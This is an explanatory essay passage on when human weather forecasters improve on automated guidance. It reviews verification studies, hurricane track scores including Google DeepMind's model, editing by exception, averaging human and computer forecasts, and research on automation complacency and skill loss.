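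In 2012 Novak and colleagues compared the forecasters' accuracy on a 5 km grid with that of the American and European models and their ensembles. The forecasters were more accurate than all of them when the models' recurring errors were left in. Once software had removed those errors, the average of the European ensemble was significantly more accurate than the forecasters for days five to seven. Both comparisons used the same forecasters and underlying models on nearly the same days, so they differed mainly in whether the models' recurring errors had been removed.

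The forecasters also had access to that ensemble. They routinely weighted models that software had already corrected, then edited the result. For days five to seven, they would have done better, on average, to publish one of their inputs unchanged. They could not be sure in advance which one, but the result suggests that choosing and adjusting models by hand can make forecasts worse.

An earlier comparison was more favourable to forecasters. *Emerging Trends in the Role of the American Forecaster*, by Novak, Bailey and colleagues, estimated that the centre's medium-range forecasts were about 5 per cent better than European ensemble output. That estimate dates from before March 2013, when the centre was still called the Hydrometeorological Prediction Center. But the 2014 paper concluded that it was "premature to claim superiority" for people until they significantly beat the best guidance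 available.

This conclusion rests on two years of data and two weather elements. Wind, cloud cover and visibility did not yet have a full set of corrected guidance, so forecasters would have been compared with weaker guidance for those elements. Forecasters can also improve. Their lead over the European model's rainfall forecasts nearly doubled in five years. Novak and colleagues, drawing on their own experience at the centre, attributed this to forecasters starting from the best guidance and changing it only when they were highly confident.

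### Adding a person to a probability forecast

Mass predicted in 2004 that people would find it very difficult to improve calibrated probabilities. The earlier slides by Novak and colleagues are relevant here because the centre's forecasters contributed to probabilities without producing them directly. A forecaster supplied a single most likely amount of rain or snow, and software then shifted an ensemble's range of possible amounts so that the forecaster's figure became the most likely value.

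In the winter of 2010–11, adding the forecaster's figure to the ensemble improved the forecast probabilities of snowfall reaching 1, 2, 4 and 6 inches. For rain, adding it gave about the same score as the ensemble alone in the cool season and no improvement in the warm season.

According to the same slides, however, rainfall forecasters improved most on the European model's short-range forecasts in the warm season. The two findings are compatible because they compare forecasters with different baselines. A single model run puts each summer storm in one place, often the wrong one, and a forecaster can move it. An ensemble already spreads the storms over many places, which probably leaves the forecaster much less to correct.

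The snowfall result shows that forecasters can still improve probabilities, at least with the ensembles of 2010. But it comes from one winter, and when Novak and colleagues asked whether forecasters can add value to probabilities, they answered "maybe". They also warned that the workload made it difficult to adjust probabilities by hand for several thresholds.

### Do people help most in big events?

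Many forecasters would accept much of this but argue that their edits shouldn't be judged on routine days. In *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication*, Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues (2022) granted that automated tools may surpass human forecasters in accuracy, and expected forecasters' control over the grids to shrink to high-impact events. That makes sense only if forecasters do better in those events than they do on average.

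Averaging errors over all days can hide such a gain or even make it look like a loss. Suppose an automated forecast is wrong by 2°F on 98 days out of 100 and by 10°F on the other two. A forecaster reduces the two large errors to 7°F but adds 0.1°F to the error on each of the other 98 days. The average error rises from 2.16°F to 2.20°F, so the forecaster's edits appear to make the forecasts worse, even though they cut the error by 30% on the two days that mattered most.

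There are good physical reasons to expect such gains. *Opportunities for Human Forecasters to Improve Upon Model Forecasts*, by Jascourt and Bua, describes a case from 6 January 2002. A weather balloon near Atlanta measured a wind of 100 knots, but the models' starting state was wrong by about 50 knots over western Georgia. Every member of the American ensembles also started from a poor state, and none predicted the snowstorm that soon began over Pennsylvania and New York. A forecaster who compared the balloon's reading with the model could have seen that the disturbance was stronger than the model showed, and moved the forecast snow further north and west.

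Jascourt and Bua trained forecasters and chose their cases for teaching. The cases show that people had chances to improve on the models' forecasts, but not how often they did so.

Blends can understate extreme weather. If one model predicts 20 inches of snow and four predict none, a simple average gives 4 inches, which no model predicted. The National Weather Service acknowledged in webinar notes on version 5.0 of the Blend, released in May 2026, that blending weakens the signals of major events. Correcting the Blend for extremes would require records of many past extremes, which are rare by definition.

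Scores for unusual days only partly support the forecasters. In the 2003 trial, Baars and colleagues picked out days when the high or low differed by at least 10°F from the day before. On those days, the forecasters' average error was 3.64°F and the averaged MOS's was 3.48°F. The forecasters' deficit had grown from 0.06°F to 0.16°F, when the claim implies it should have shrunk.

The full-year study's results were more favorable to forecasters. Mass and Baars found that forecasters did best relative to MOS on the first day and when temperatures were far from the seasonal normal. Testing days with unusual temperatures is different from testing days with large temperature changes. A jump of 10°F may only bring the temperature back to normal, while the fifth day of a heatwave is still unusually hot even if the temperature hasn't changed. Doing best relative to MOS is also a weaker result than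 beating the average of several MOS forecasts.

For heavy rain, Novak and colleagues used a threshold of 3 inches in 24 hours. On the first day, the forecasters significantly beat the GFS in 2012 and the European model in both 2011 and 2012, but they only matched the automated blend. By the third day, they had no significant lead over any of the three. So forecasters improved heavy-rain forecasts more on the first day than on the third, but only compared with a single model.

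The most encouraging result for forecasters is that their large changes helped more than their small ones. In 2012, when the centre's forecasters made small changes to the MOS highs for days four to seven, they reduced the error by about 5 per cent. When they changed MOS by more than 8°F, which was rare, they usually moved it in the right direction and reduced the error by nearly 15 per cent. These figures come closer than the other scores to measuring the effect of an edit, because they group the cases by how much the forecaster changed MOS. The forecasters could evidently sometimes tell when MOS was badly wrong.

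It is harder to say how much of that ability was their own insight. Forecasters could see the European model, and one who moved the GFS-based MOS 8°F towards it might have gained accuracy simply by preferring the better model, which software could also do. Novak and colleagues called for tests of large changes against stronger guidance in the most critical weather.

Mass's 2018 scores have the same gap. The graphs showed only averages, so one reader of the post asked for the largest errors made by people and by software.

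### Hurricane forecasters and Google DeepMind

Hurricanes are a demanding test of the claim about big events. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center write an official forecast for each storm every six hours, and after the season the centre publishes the errors of the official forecasts beside those of the models. The centre first used machine-learning models in real time in the 2025 season. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed one of them in partnership with the centre.

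*Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the average distance between the forecast and actual positions of each storm's centre. The table also includes the corrected consensus, an automated blend that weights models by past performance and adjusts for their biases. Distances are in nautical miles (about 1.85 km each).

| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: corrected consensus | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: corrected consensus | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
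|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 31.3 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 52.5 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 87.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 57.3 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 118.4 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 81.5 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 162.4 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 121.3 | 87.3 |

Here forecasters did beat a bias-corrected blend at most lead times in both oceans, by about 7 per cent at 72 hours in the Atlantic. They also avoided following a bad model. The GFS's five-day track errors in the Atlantic were the highest in 20 years, according to preliminary scores in Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). The official forecast is usually less accurate when the GFS does badly, but in 2025 the official errors stayed below the centre's five-year average.

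DeepMind's model was even better over much of the forecast range. Cangialosi and colleagues call its short-range advantage in the Atlantic slight, but at 72 hours it was 15 nautical miles, or 18 per cent. In the eastern Pacific the advantage reached 27 per cent at 96 hours. Where the forecasters clearly beat DeepMind on track, the margins were small, such as 3 per cent at five days in the Atlantic.

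The forecasters' track errors in the Pacific were record lows at lead times from 24 to 120 hours. The year before, official track errors in the Atlantic had also been record lows at every lead time, as Cangialosi and Martinez (2025) reported in *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season*.

In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the official forecast beats any individual model over many storms. It did beat the best individual model in the centre's Atlantic track scores for 2023–25, which exclude DeepMind's model, but not in the 2025 track scores in the table.

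By September 2026 DeepMind's lead at long range had grown. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist at a Florida television station, reported in *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (Local 10, 2026) that its track forecasts were beating the official ones by up to 30 per cent at five days. In the 2025 table, its five-day lead was only about 6 per cent with the two oceans combined. The 2026 figures came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane centre, and covered the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September.

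These leads come from small samples. The 2025 table has 59 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, and many are successive forecasts for the same storm, which tend to have similar errors. The 2026 figures cover an unfinished season. But DeepMind has now been ahead at most lead times two years in a row, and it is improving. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August that its model's three-day cyclone forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones.

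The comparison also differs from the older ones because forecasters could consult the winning model, and could have matched it by copying its track. In 2025 they were still learning when to trust it. Forecasters who hesitate over an unfamiliar model will lose some accuracy whenever it is right, and the scores don't show whether the loss came from that hesitation or from poor judgement.

Forecasters compare better with automated forecasts on wind strength. In 2025 they were about as accurate as DeepMind in the Atlantic and more accurate at every lead time in the eastern Pacific, where their error at 72 hours was 10.5 knots and DeepMind's was 12.9. Lowry found that the two were still level in 2026, while the corrected consensus was doing best.

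Storms that undergo rapid intensification, meaning they strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day, are among the most dangerous and hardest to forecast. From 2023 to 2025, official forecasts caught more of these episodes than the models did. They also had a higher critical success index, which penalizes false alarms as well as misses, so forecasters did not catch more episodes simply by predicting them more often. This is the best evidence here that people make forecasts of a dangerous event more accurate. But DeepMind's model was available in only the last of the three seasons, so the result mainly compares forecasters with older models.

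The track of Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, was very hard to forecast because the winds steering the storm were weak and the models' predictions varied widely. Four days before landfall, the official forecast was within 11 nautical miles of the true track. NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, reported that its forecasters' official forecasts beat nearly every model, but that DeepMind's were comparable or slightly better.

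Part of DeepMind's lead may arise because forecasters choose to move the official track gradually until they are confident that a shift is real. Model tracks can swing from one run to the next, and an emergency manager cannot keep reversing an evacuation plan. Lowry wrote that the hurricane centre knows this approach makes its forecasts somewhat less accurate.

For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the western Hawaiian islands in September 2026, DeepMind's track errors were much lower overall than those of the official forecast. But DeepMind's early forecasts jumped about, while the official track shifted steadily east. Franklin judged that the official forecast had settled sooner on the right track for the storm's closest approach.

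## When is an intervention worth making?

A change to an automated forecast is worth making if the forecaster has information that the guidance lacks, the change is large enough to alter somebody's decision, and it reaches that person in time. In the coastal-town example, lowering the high from 81°F to 73°F because of fog passes all three tests if the new figure goes out before people set off for the beach. Changing 79°F to 80°F on the day without fog fails at least the first two.

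Few temperature forecasts offer such an opportunity. Based on the 1993 figures that Brooks used, forecasts of one town's daily highs and lows were off by more than 5°F about twice a week and by more than 10°F about 14 times a year. But Brooks noted that the large misses tend to come in the most difficult weather, when the models help least and forecasters have to rely on their own understanding of the atmosphere.

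A forecaster can improve an automated forecast by knowing about a flaw in it, even without any special insight into tomorrow's weather. In south-western Western Australia, the automated wind forecasts were persistently too light because some outside organisations' weather stations had wind gauges at non-standard heights, and their readings had contaminated the calibration data. Forecasters who knew about the bias raised the forecast wind speeds. In *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations*, Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) reported from the Australian Bureau of Meteorology that this improved the short-range forecasts in the winter of 2023 by roughly one to two "lead days". A gain of one lead day means that the forecast for two days ahead is as good as the old forecast for one day ahead. Computer models have historically taken about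 a decade to gain one lead day.

Small habitual adjustments can make forecasts less accurate. In the dry season of 2016, forecasters in Australia's Northern Territory were making automated temperature forecasts worse by adjusting them, but had no scores to show this. Once they saw the scores, they mostly left the temperatures alone. According to Loveday and colleagues, the short-range forecasts improved by the equivalent of more than one day of lead time in the following seasons.

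How large a change must be to be worth making depends on who uses the forecast. Lowering a temperature from 60°F to 56°F will alter hardly anyone's plans, but lowering it from 34°F to 31°F may decide whether a road crew spreads salt. The crew also needs the forecast in time, so if editing delays it, the improvement has to be worth the delay. Carroll reports in *Recent developments in field modification* that at the Met Office in the winter of 2002–03, forecasters' edits raised the share of snow events that were correctly forecast by as much as cutting the lead time by 9 to 12 hours would have. That improvement is well worth an hour of editing. The same forecasters made the forecasts of lighter rain worse, so any time they spent on those was wasted.

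### A thousand invented forecasts

An invented example shows how the gains and losses add up. Out of 1,000 automated temperature forecasts, 950 are ordinary, with an average error of 2°, and 50 are busts, with an average error of 8°. One forecaster edits everything, which makes the ordinary forecasts 0.2° worse and reduces the average error on the busts to 5°. Another edits only the forecasts that look like busts. This forecaster catches 30 of the busts and also reduces their average error to 5°, but mistakes 30 ordinary forecasts for busts and makes each 0.5° worse.

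| | Automated only | Edit everything | Edit by exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts changed | 0 | 1,000 | 60 |
| Average error, 950 ordinary forecasts | 2.00° | 2.20° | 2.02° |
| Average error, 50 busts | 8.0° | 5.0° | 6.2° |
| Average error, all forecasts | 2.30° | 2.34° | 2.23° |

Editing by exception gives the lowest average error, and would do so even if the forecaster were much worse at spotting busts. Each caught bust removes 3° of error and each false alarm adds 0.5°, so the 30 false alarms add 15° in total, which five caught busts offset. With this many false alarms, editing by exception therefore beats pure automation if the forecaster catches more than five of the 50 busts, or 10 per cent.

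At that break-even point, 30 of the forecaster's 35 changes are mistakes. For a single forecast, if *p* is the chance that it is a bust, a change helps on average when 3*p* is greater than 0.5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above one in seven. A forecast picked at random has a one-in-twenty chance of being a bust, so a warning sign has to raise that chance only about threefold to be worth acting on. That is enough only while mistaken changes do little harm. With 200 false alarms, the forecaster would need to catch more than 33 of the 50 busts for the changes to help overall.

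Editing by exception is worse for people affected by the 20 busts that nobody caught. Compared with editing everything, it reduces total error by 175° across the ordinary forecasts but leaves 60° more across the busts. If a degree of error on a bust does more than about three times as much harm as a degree on an ordinary day, editing everything is the better choice. However, the example favors editing everything by assuming that someone who works through 1,000 forecasts still improves every bust. A forecaster who edits by exception could do as well on the busts by catching all 50, so the case for this method depends heavily on how many the forecaster catches.

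Brooks suggested that a service first measure how well forecasters distinguish days when they can add value from days when they can't, and then how well they do on the days they pick.

### How to find the exceptions

Disagreement among models is an obvious warning sign, and Purcell and Carlsen, two meteorologists at the Canadian weather service's Winnipeg office, tested its use in the autumn of 2004. For about ten weeks Carlsen, who had the office's best scores that year, reviewed the automated forecasts for days three to five in five Prairie cities. Carlsen averaged these forecasts with those of several models and private companies. Carlsen usually kept the automated temperature if it was within three degrees of this average, and otherwise investigated and decided whether to change it. Cloud cover and the chance of precipitation had similar thresholds.

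Carlsen made 495 changes, and 72 per cent were improvements, but together the changes reduced overall error by only 4 per cent. A deliberately crude program reduced it by 9 per cent, using rules such as raising the day's high whenever it was less than nine degrees above the low. Carlsen's changes worked best for cloud cover and daytime highs, where the automated forecasts had recurring biases that a few lines of code could remove. For rain and snow, which the public cared about most, only 27 of 75 changes helped.

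The test covered one forecaster in one autumn, when the guidance for the Prairies is usually at its worst, so the gains would probably have been smaller in other months. The rain and snow results still suggest that a forecaster needs a good reason to prefer an alternative, even when a wide gap between sources makes a forecast doubtful. Some forecasts that Carlsen left alone because the sources agreed had significant errors. A forecaster who intervened only when sources disagreed would also have missed the Pennsylvania and New York snowstorm in Jascourt and Bua's teaching case, which no member of the American ensembles predicted.

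Fresh observations can expose errors that all the models share. Estupiñán, the science officer at the National Weather Service's office in Brownsville, Texas, used a local case from 14 January 2010 in a training lesson. The models and the national guidance predicted light to moderate rain over the southern tip of the state. Analyses of that afternoon's observations showed a sharp contrast between moist and drier air across the area, and the air was unstable enough for thunderstorms, which did form. Without the storms, 0.1 to 0.25 inches of rain might have been about right, but the area got 0.5 to 3 inches in 24 hours. A forecaster watching the observations could have raised the rainfall forecast before most of the rain fell. However, the case is easier to read in hindsight, and Estupiñán chose it for teaching.

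Estupiñán's other case is about leaving the forecast alone. In August 2010, Dallas and Fort Worth were in a long spell of highs around 100°F. The weather pattern was not going to change for four days, and MOS forecasts had been slightly too warm. Estupiñán advised forecasters either to repeat the recent temperatures or to make a simple correction for the bias. Hours of analysis would have produced only a minor adjustment.

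A service can also keep a list of known failures in its automated forecasts. Australian procedures introduced in 2018 and 2019 limit interventions in the longer-range forecast to cases where the automated forecast has a known weakness and the weather would significantly affect the community. Forecasters record when and why they intervene so that developers can improve the guidance (Just and Foley, 2020, *Streamlining the graphical forecast process*).

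If developers succeed in automating an edit, forecasters no longer need to make it. Loveday and colleagues found that Australian forecasters were substantially improving the automated winds on high mountain peaks. They interviewed the forecasters, wrote similar techniques into software and tested it on past forecasts. For days five to seven, the software was more accurate than the forecasters' edited forecasts, probably because it made the correction every time.

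Finally, a service can decide when to change an automated forecast by asking what users would do differently. *The changing role of operational meteorologists* (Sturrock and Griffiths, 2020) describes a table that Australian forecasters use for this. Forecasters rate how likely the expected weather is and how valuable a change would be to the community. The table has three possible results: no intervention, intervention recommended or intervention required. If an event is six days away and each possible scenario is unlikely, intervention is recommended only when its value is extremely high, as with a possible tropical cyclone.

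Forecasters applied these rules on 8 October 2019, when bushfires were burning in north-eastern New South Wales and south-eastern Queensland. The models showed 10 to 20 mm of rain over the fires three to four days later, which suggested widespread relief. Forecasters expected thunderstorms, with less than 1 mm in some places and well over 20 mm in others. Lightning could also start new fires, and gusts could spread the existing ones. The forecasters largely kept the automated chance of rain but changed the thunderstorm forecast, so that fire crews would know what kind of rain to expect. Widespread storms followed, with many totals around 10 mm and a few of up to 50 mm.

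If the same storms had been heading for an area without fire or drought, the forecasters would have left the forecast alone, even though the error in the guidance would have been the same. A test based only on the size of the expected error would give the same result in both cases.

Scoring forecasts against user thresholds can also show whether such interventions work. In Australia's "Black Summer" of 2019–20, official and automated forecasts of maximum temperature differed little on the ordinary error score. Loveday and colleagues then used a score that counted errors only in the range above the local 97th percentile, and found that forecasters had gained about one day of lead time at short range. Forecasts of extreme heat that never came also counted as errors, so forecasters could not do well simply by always predicting heat.

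### What an edit costs

An edit that improves the forecast in one place can make the whole forecast less useful. Australian forecasters worked in seven regions, and Sturrock and Griffiths report that in extreme cases the forecast rain, storms or fog stopped abruptly at a state border. An automated forecast for the whole country has no such breaks until somebody edits one side of a border. A forecaster who changes one element may also have to change others to match, as in the Anchorage example of temperature and dewpoint. In Australia, forecasters had to check that wave heights still matched the wind. Some also changed the grids only to get the wording they wanted from the text software, which made the published numbers less accurate.

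Interventions can also do harm over several days if they make successive forecasts flip-flop. ECMWF's user guide distinguishes flip-flopping from a trend with two series of forecasts for the same day's temperature. Successive forecasts are 18, 16, 16, 15 and 14°C in the first series, and 17, 13, 16, 12 and 18°C in the second. The first moves 4 degrees in all and ends 4 degrees from where it began, while the second moves 17 degrees in all and ends 1 degree from where it began. Someone planning an outdoor event could adapt to the first but would soon stop believing the second. *Spare change*, a paper on evaluating revised forecasts, raises the same concern about emergency managers, who make plans from early forecasts and then have to alter them.

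Griffiths, Foley and colleagues note in *Flip-Flop Index* (2018) that forecasters are reluctant to change a published forecast if they think they may have to change it back. The same worry applies to automated forecasts, since each new model run can change them, and Australian forecasters raised it as an objection to starting from fresh guidance every time. However, Just and Foley report that when the Bureau measured stability, forecasts based on a blend of models were in many cases steadier than the official ones. An isolated edit can also cause a flip-flop. If a forecaster changes 81 to 73 and the next automated forecast restores 81, the public sees two changes that neither the forecaster nor the software would have produced alone.

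### Averaging the forecaster with the computer

Harvey Stern, a meteorologist at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, thought that forecasters should make their own forecast and have a formula combine it with the automated one, rather than edit the automated forecast themselves. Stern drew on research into business forecasting, which had found that adjusting a statistical forecast by hand was the least effective way of adding human judgement to it. One reason is that people introduce biases. Stern had found in earlier work that forecasters overcompensated for their previous temperature errors.

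The argument for combining is mathematical. Suppose the human and automated forecasts have no overall bias and the same typical error σ (the root-mean-square error), and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 1 means that they always make the same mistake, and 0 means that one forecast's mistakes tell you nothing about the other's. The error of the simple average is half the sum of the two errors, so its variance is

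(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) / 4 = σ²(1 + ρ) / 2.

If each forecast has a typical error σ of 2° and the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.6, the variance of the average's error is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, which gives a typical error of 1.79°. That is about 11 per cent smaller than the error of either forecast, without any new information about the weather. At the same correlation, averaging a 2° forecast with a less accurate one still helps as long as the second one's typical error is below about 2.47°. But if forecasters copy the guidance and ρ rises to 0.9, averaging two 2° forecasts reduces the error only to 1.95°.

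Stern's system for Melbourne averaged forecasts in stages, giving the official human forecast half the total weight. In one example, a statistical model gave a 62 per cent chance of rain and the American GFS model implied 100 per cent, which average to 81. The system averaged that with its own forecast from the day before, 65 per cent, to get 73. It then averaged 73 with the 47 per cent implied by the official forecast's wording, and published 60. Including the previous day's figure made the forecast change less from one day to the next.

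The system ran in real time from 20 August 2005. Stern, in *The Future Role of Humans in the Weather Forecasting Process*, gives the results of the first year, for forecasts one to seven days ahead:

| Melbourne, first year | Official forecast | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error, daily high | 2.82°C | 2.49°C |
| Root-mean-square error, nightly low | 2.39°C | 2.27°C |
| Correct on rain or no rain | 70.1% | 76.8% |
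| Critical success index, thunder | 0.179 | 0.216 |
| False-alarm ratio, thunder | 0.429 | 0.629 |
| Critical success index, fog | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| False-alarm ratio, fog | 0.589 | 0.661 |
| Typical change in forecast high from one day's issue to the next | 1.86°C | 1.36°C |

Across rainfall, general weather and temperature, the combined forecasts explained 41.3 per cent of the variation in the weather, compared with 33.4 per cent for the official ones. The combined forecasts were also steadier, and they correctly predicted more thunderstorms and fogs, but with more false alarms.

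The gains lasted, though they shrank over time. After 1,000 days, the combined forecasts were right about rain 6.6 percentage points more often than the official ones, and their mean squared temperature error was 0.81 squared degrees lower (Stern, *Combining Automated and Human Predictions*). By the end of 2010, the average gains since the start had fallen to 5.1 points and 0.69 squared degrees (Stern, Campbell and colleagues, *Towards the Effective Communication of Weather and Climate Information*). In one of the six calendar years, the gain for rain was only 0.3 points.

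These results show that the official forecasts could have been better, but not that the mixture needed a human contribution. The real-time trial compared the mixture only with the official forecasts, and some of the gain must have come from averaging several automated forecasts, which needs no forecaster. The best evidence of what forecasters added comes from 100 days in early 2005, before the trial. Over those days, the official forecasts explained 42.3 per cent of the variation, the automated ones 43.2 per cent, and a combination calculated afterwards 50.2 per cent. So forecasters did add something to that automated system, which relied on a single global model. They would probably have added less to a blend of many corrected models.

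Combining by formula also weakens an intervention when the forecaster has special knowledge. If the computer predicts 81°F for the foggy coast and the forecaster correctly predicts 73, the average is 77, and half the correction is lost. Something similar seems to have happened in Melbourne, where forecasters had worked for years on predicting fog at the airport. Their critical success index for fog on the first day was 0.353, and combining reduced it to 0.273. Stern suggested that the forecasters were already so skilled that adding the automated forecast made their forecasts worse.

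A service could avoid this by averaging on ordinary days and letting the forecaster override the result on exceptional ones. The Korea Meteorological Administration has worked on combining the two kinds of forecast when forecasters reject the automated one, according to *An Algorithm Combining for Objective Prediction with Subjective Forecast Information*. But Stern's method still requires a person to make a complete forecast every day, without seeing the combined result first. It may improve accuracy, but it doesn't free forecasters' time for dangerous weather, as supervision is supposed to do.

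## Can forecasters who seldom intervene stay alert and skilled?

Editing by exception works only if forecasters notice when the automated forecast is wrong and know how to correct it. After watching it succeed for weeks, they may fail at either. Their attention may drift so that they miss a sign of trouble, which psychologists call a failure of vigilance. They may stop checking because the automation is nearly always right, which is complacency. Or they may suspect an error but no longer be able to work out the weather without the computer's answer, which is skill loss.

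In the coastal-town example, an inattentive forecaster looks at the satellite picture without noticing the fog bank. A complacent forecaster never opens the picture, or sees the fog and assumes the model has accounted for it. A forecaster who has lost skill sees the fog and distrusts the forecast of 81°F, but can't judge whether the fog will clear by noon. The public gets the same wrong forecast in every case, but the remedies differ. For example, an alarm would help the inattentive forecaster but not one who has forgotten how fog behaves.

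### Snellman's warning

By the mid-1970s an American forecaster could come to work, accept the output of the models and MOS, put it into words and go home without using any meteorological knowledge. Leonard Snellman (1977), in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, called this habit "meteorological cancer" because it was spreading slowly. Snellman, who headed scientific services in the National Weather Service's Western Region, thought the incentives encouraged it. Forecasters who departed from the guidance were usually criticized when they were wrong but seldom praised when they were right.

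Snellman argued against managers who wanted forecasters to work on the first few hours of the forecast and leave the rest to MOS, which is close to what Mass proposed in 2004. He predicted that if weather services took people out of much of the process, or stopped motivating them, the habit of accepting guidance would grow rapidly and the final forecasts would suffer significantly. He compared asking forecasters to accept guidance until a critical situation arises to asking an athlete to perform in a big game without ever practising.

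Snellman's evidence that the decline had begun was thin. Scores for Chicago fell slightly over six years and then rose for two. Snellman suggested that the scores fell because forecasters had become reluctant to depart from guidance, and rose because MOS forecasts improved, but admitted that this explanation needed more support. Snellman also joked that the same graph could show that Chicago's forecasts improved after 1951 because Snellman had left the office.

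A contest among the Western Region's offices produced more persuasive results. From December 1975 the region ranked its offices by how much their rain probabilities improved on MOS's Brier score, and sent them the results every week. The forecasters' lead over MOS had been shrinking since 1972, but that winter it grew, and the region issued its best rain probabilities up to that time. The lead grew even in the later periods of the forecast, where managers thought people had least to offer.

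The data cover only one winter and include no comparison group, so the weather could explain the improvement. If the contest did cause it, forecasters must still have had the skill and not been using it, because they could hardly have relearned meteorology in a few weeks. That looks like complacency or low motivation, both of which are easier to reverse than skill loss.

Forecasts have become much more accurate on average since 1977, but mainly because the models improved, so this can't show whether forecasters' own skill has declined. Charles Doswell, an experienced observer, thought it had. In *Chuck Doswell comments* (2011), a post on a weather blog, he remarked that fewer forecasters had any idea what to do without models. This was an opinion not based on a test.

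In *Whither the Weather Analysis and Forecasting Process?* (2003), Lance Bosart, a meteorologist at the University at Albany in New York, predicted that forecasters who regularly relied on the models and MOS instead of thinking for themselves would fail badly when the atmosphere did something unusual. If he is right, forecasters could lose skill for years without anyone noticing, because the guidance makes up for it on ordinary days.

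David Sills, a severe-weather scientist at Environment Canada, applied the same reasoning to supervision in the Canadian Meteorological and Oceanographic Society's *CMOS Bulletin* (2009). Sills wrote that models are seldom seriously wrong, but when they are, the weather is typically of critical importance to the public and an expert can improve the forecast considerably. To do so, the expert has to recognise patterns in raw observations. People who work mostly with processed output lose that ability, and intervening occasionally when the automation goes wrong gives them too little practice to keep it. Sills therefore wanted forecasters to go through the whole sequence every day, from analysis and diagnosis to prognosis (their own view of what the atmosphere will do next).

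Sills makes a good argument for daily practice but a weaker one for keeping forecasters in the loop. Snellman's forecasters were in the loop, writing every forecast that went out, and could still do it without thinking about the weather. So were the Seattle forecasters who complained that producing grids and text crowded out diagnosis. Approving or editing a forecast exercises a forecaster's judgement only if the forecaster has first formed a view of the weather, and someone who supervises an automated forecast can form one too.

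### People who monitor machines

Factory operators faced this problem before weather forecasters did. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, studied operators who monitored automated industrial processes and took control when something went wrong. The central irony in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is that more may depend on the human operator as the automation becomes more advanced. Operators take over when conditions are abnormal, so they need more skill than usual. But they learn how the process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and automation takes away that practice. They also need time to work out the current state of a process they have only been watching.

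Bainbridge, drawing on Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms therefore have to do the routine monitoring, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarms fail.

Complacency has a different cause. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that it arises when people's manual tasks compete with the automated task for their attention. Experts are prone to it as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people follow a computer's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the computer did not flag it. For example, a forecaster might remove a correct mention of thunderstorms because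 the guidance has none, or never consider thunderstorms for the same reason.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured complacency in their 1993 paper, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. They gave 40 people a simple flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Participants were supposed to catch any faults the software missed. The software's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. Participants caught 82 per cent of the missed faults when reliability varied, but only 33 per cent when it was constant. Other participants, who only had to watch the gauges, caught nearly all of the missed faults whether or not reliability varied.

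The sessions were short and the task was simple, so the percentages may not be the same in a forecast office, but the pattern is still informative. Participants could see the faults when they looked, but how often they looked depended on how much else they had to do and whether the software had given them reason to doubt it.

A forecaster's shift meets both conditions, because the forecaster answers calls, writes briefings and watches a large area while the guidance performs steadily. In Brooks's 1993 figures, large errors were already so rare that most checks for them would have found none, and guidance has improved since. If the Parasuraman result applies to forecasters, replacing routine editing with other duties could make them worse at supervising.

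Drifting attention is probably a smaller problem in forecasting than in a control room. New radar and satellite pictures arrive every few minutes, so forecasters seldom face an unchanging display. Most errors also take hours to develop. A fog bank that a forecaster misses at 7 a.m. is usually still there at 8, whereas Mackworth's volunteers had one chance to catch each brief signal. Quiet night shifts are the most likely exception. Stuart and colleagues noted in a 2022 review that irregular hours can impair forecasters' decisions as well as their health.

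Daily feedback should also protect forecasters' skill. A plant operator may wait years for a particular fault, but a forecaster finds out the next day how warm it was. But people learn much less from the result if they made no forecast of their own. If the software predicted a high of 81°F and the temperature reached 73, any forecaster can see that the software was wrong, but one who had privately expected 74 also learns something about their own judgement.

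Forecasters get feedback on large errors less often. Brooks's figures imply that the forecast for one town misses by more than 10°F about 14 times a year. A forecaster who works 220 eight-hour shifts covers about a fifth of the year's 1,095 shifts. If forecasters had only one shift in which to catch each miss, this forecaster would be on duty for about three a year. Forecasters who cover a larger area would see more misses, though forecasts for neighbouring towns tend to be wrong on the same days.

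### Project Phoenix

Canadian forecasters ran the most direct test of how people forecast when they can't rely on models, in Winnipeg in early 2001. *Project Phoenix* (McCarthy, Purcell and Ball, 2007) describes how it worked. There was at least one precedent, a lesser-known two-week trial that the Pacific Weather Centre held in late 1982 and that Haering helped to document in *Experiment in forecasting without numerical models*.

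For two weeks, a team of three forecasters prepared noon and late-afternoon public forecasts for Alberta, Saskatchewan and Manitoba. They started from text that SCRIBE, the Canadian weather service's forecast-writing software, had generated from model output. They had no further access to model data and had to improve the text using radar, satellite pictures, ground stations and weather balloons. The same office issued its official forecasts as usual, and the organisers scored the raw SCRIBE text, the team's forecasts and the official ones against the weather that followed.

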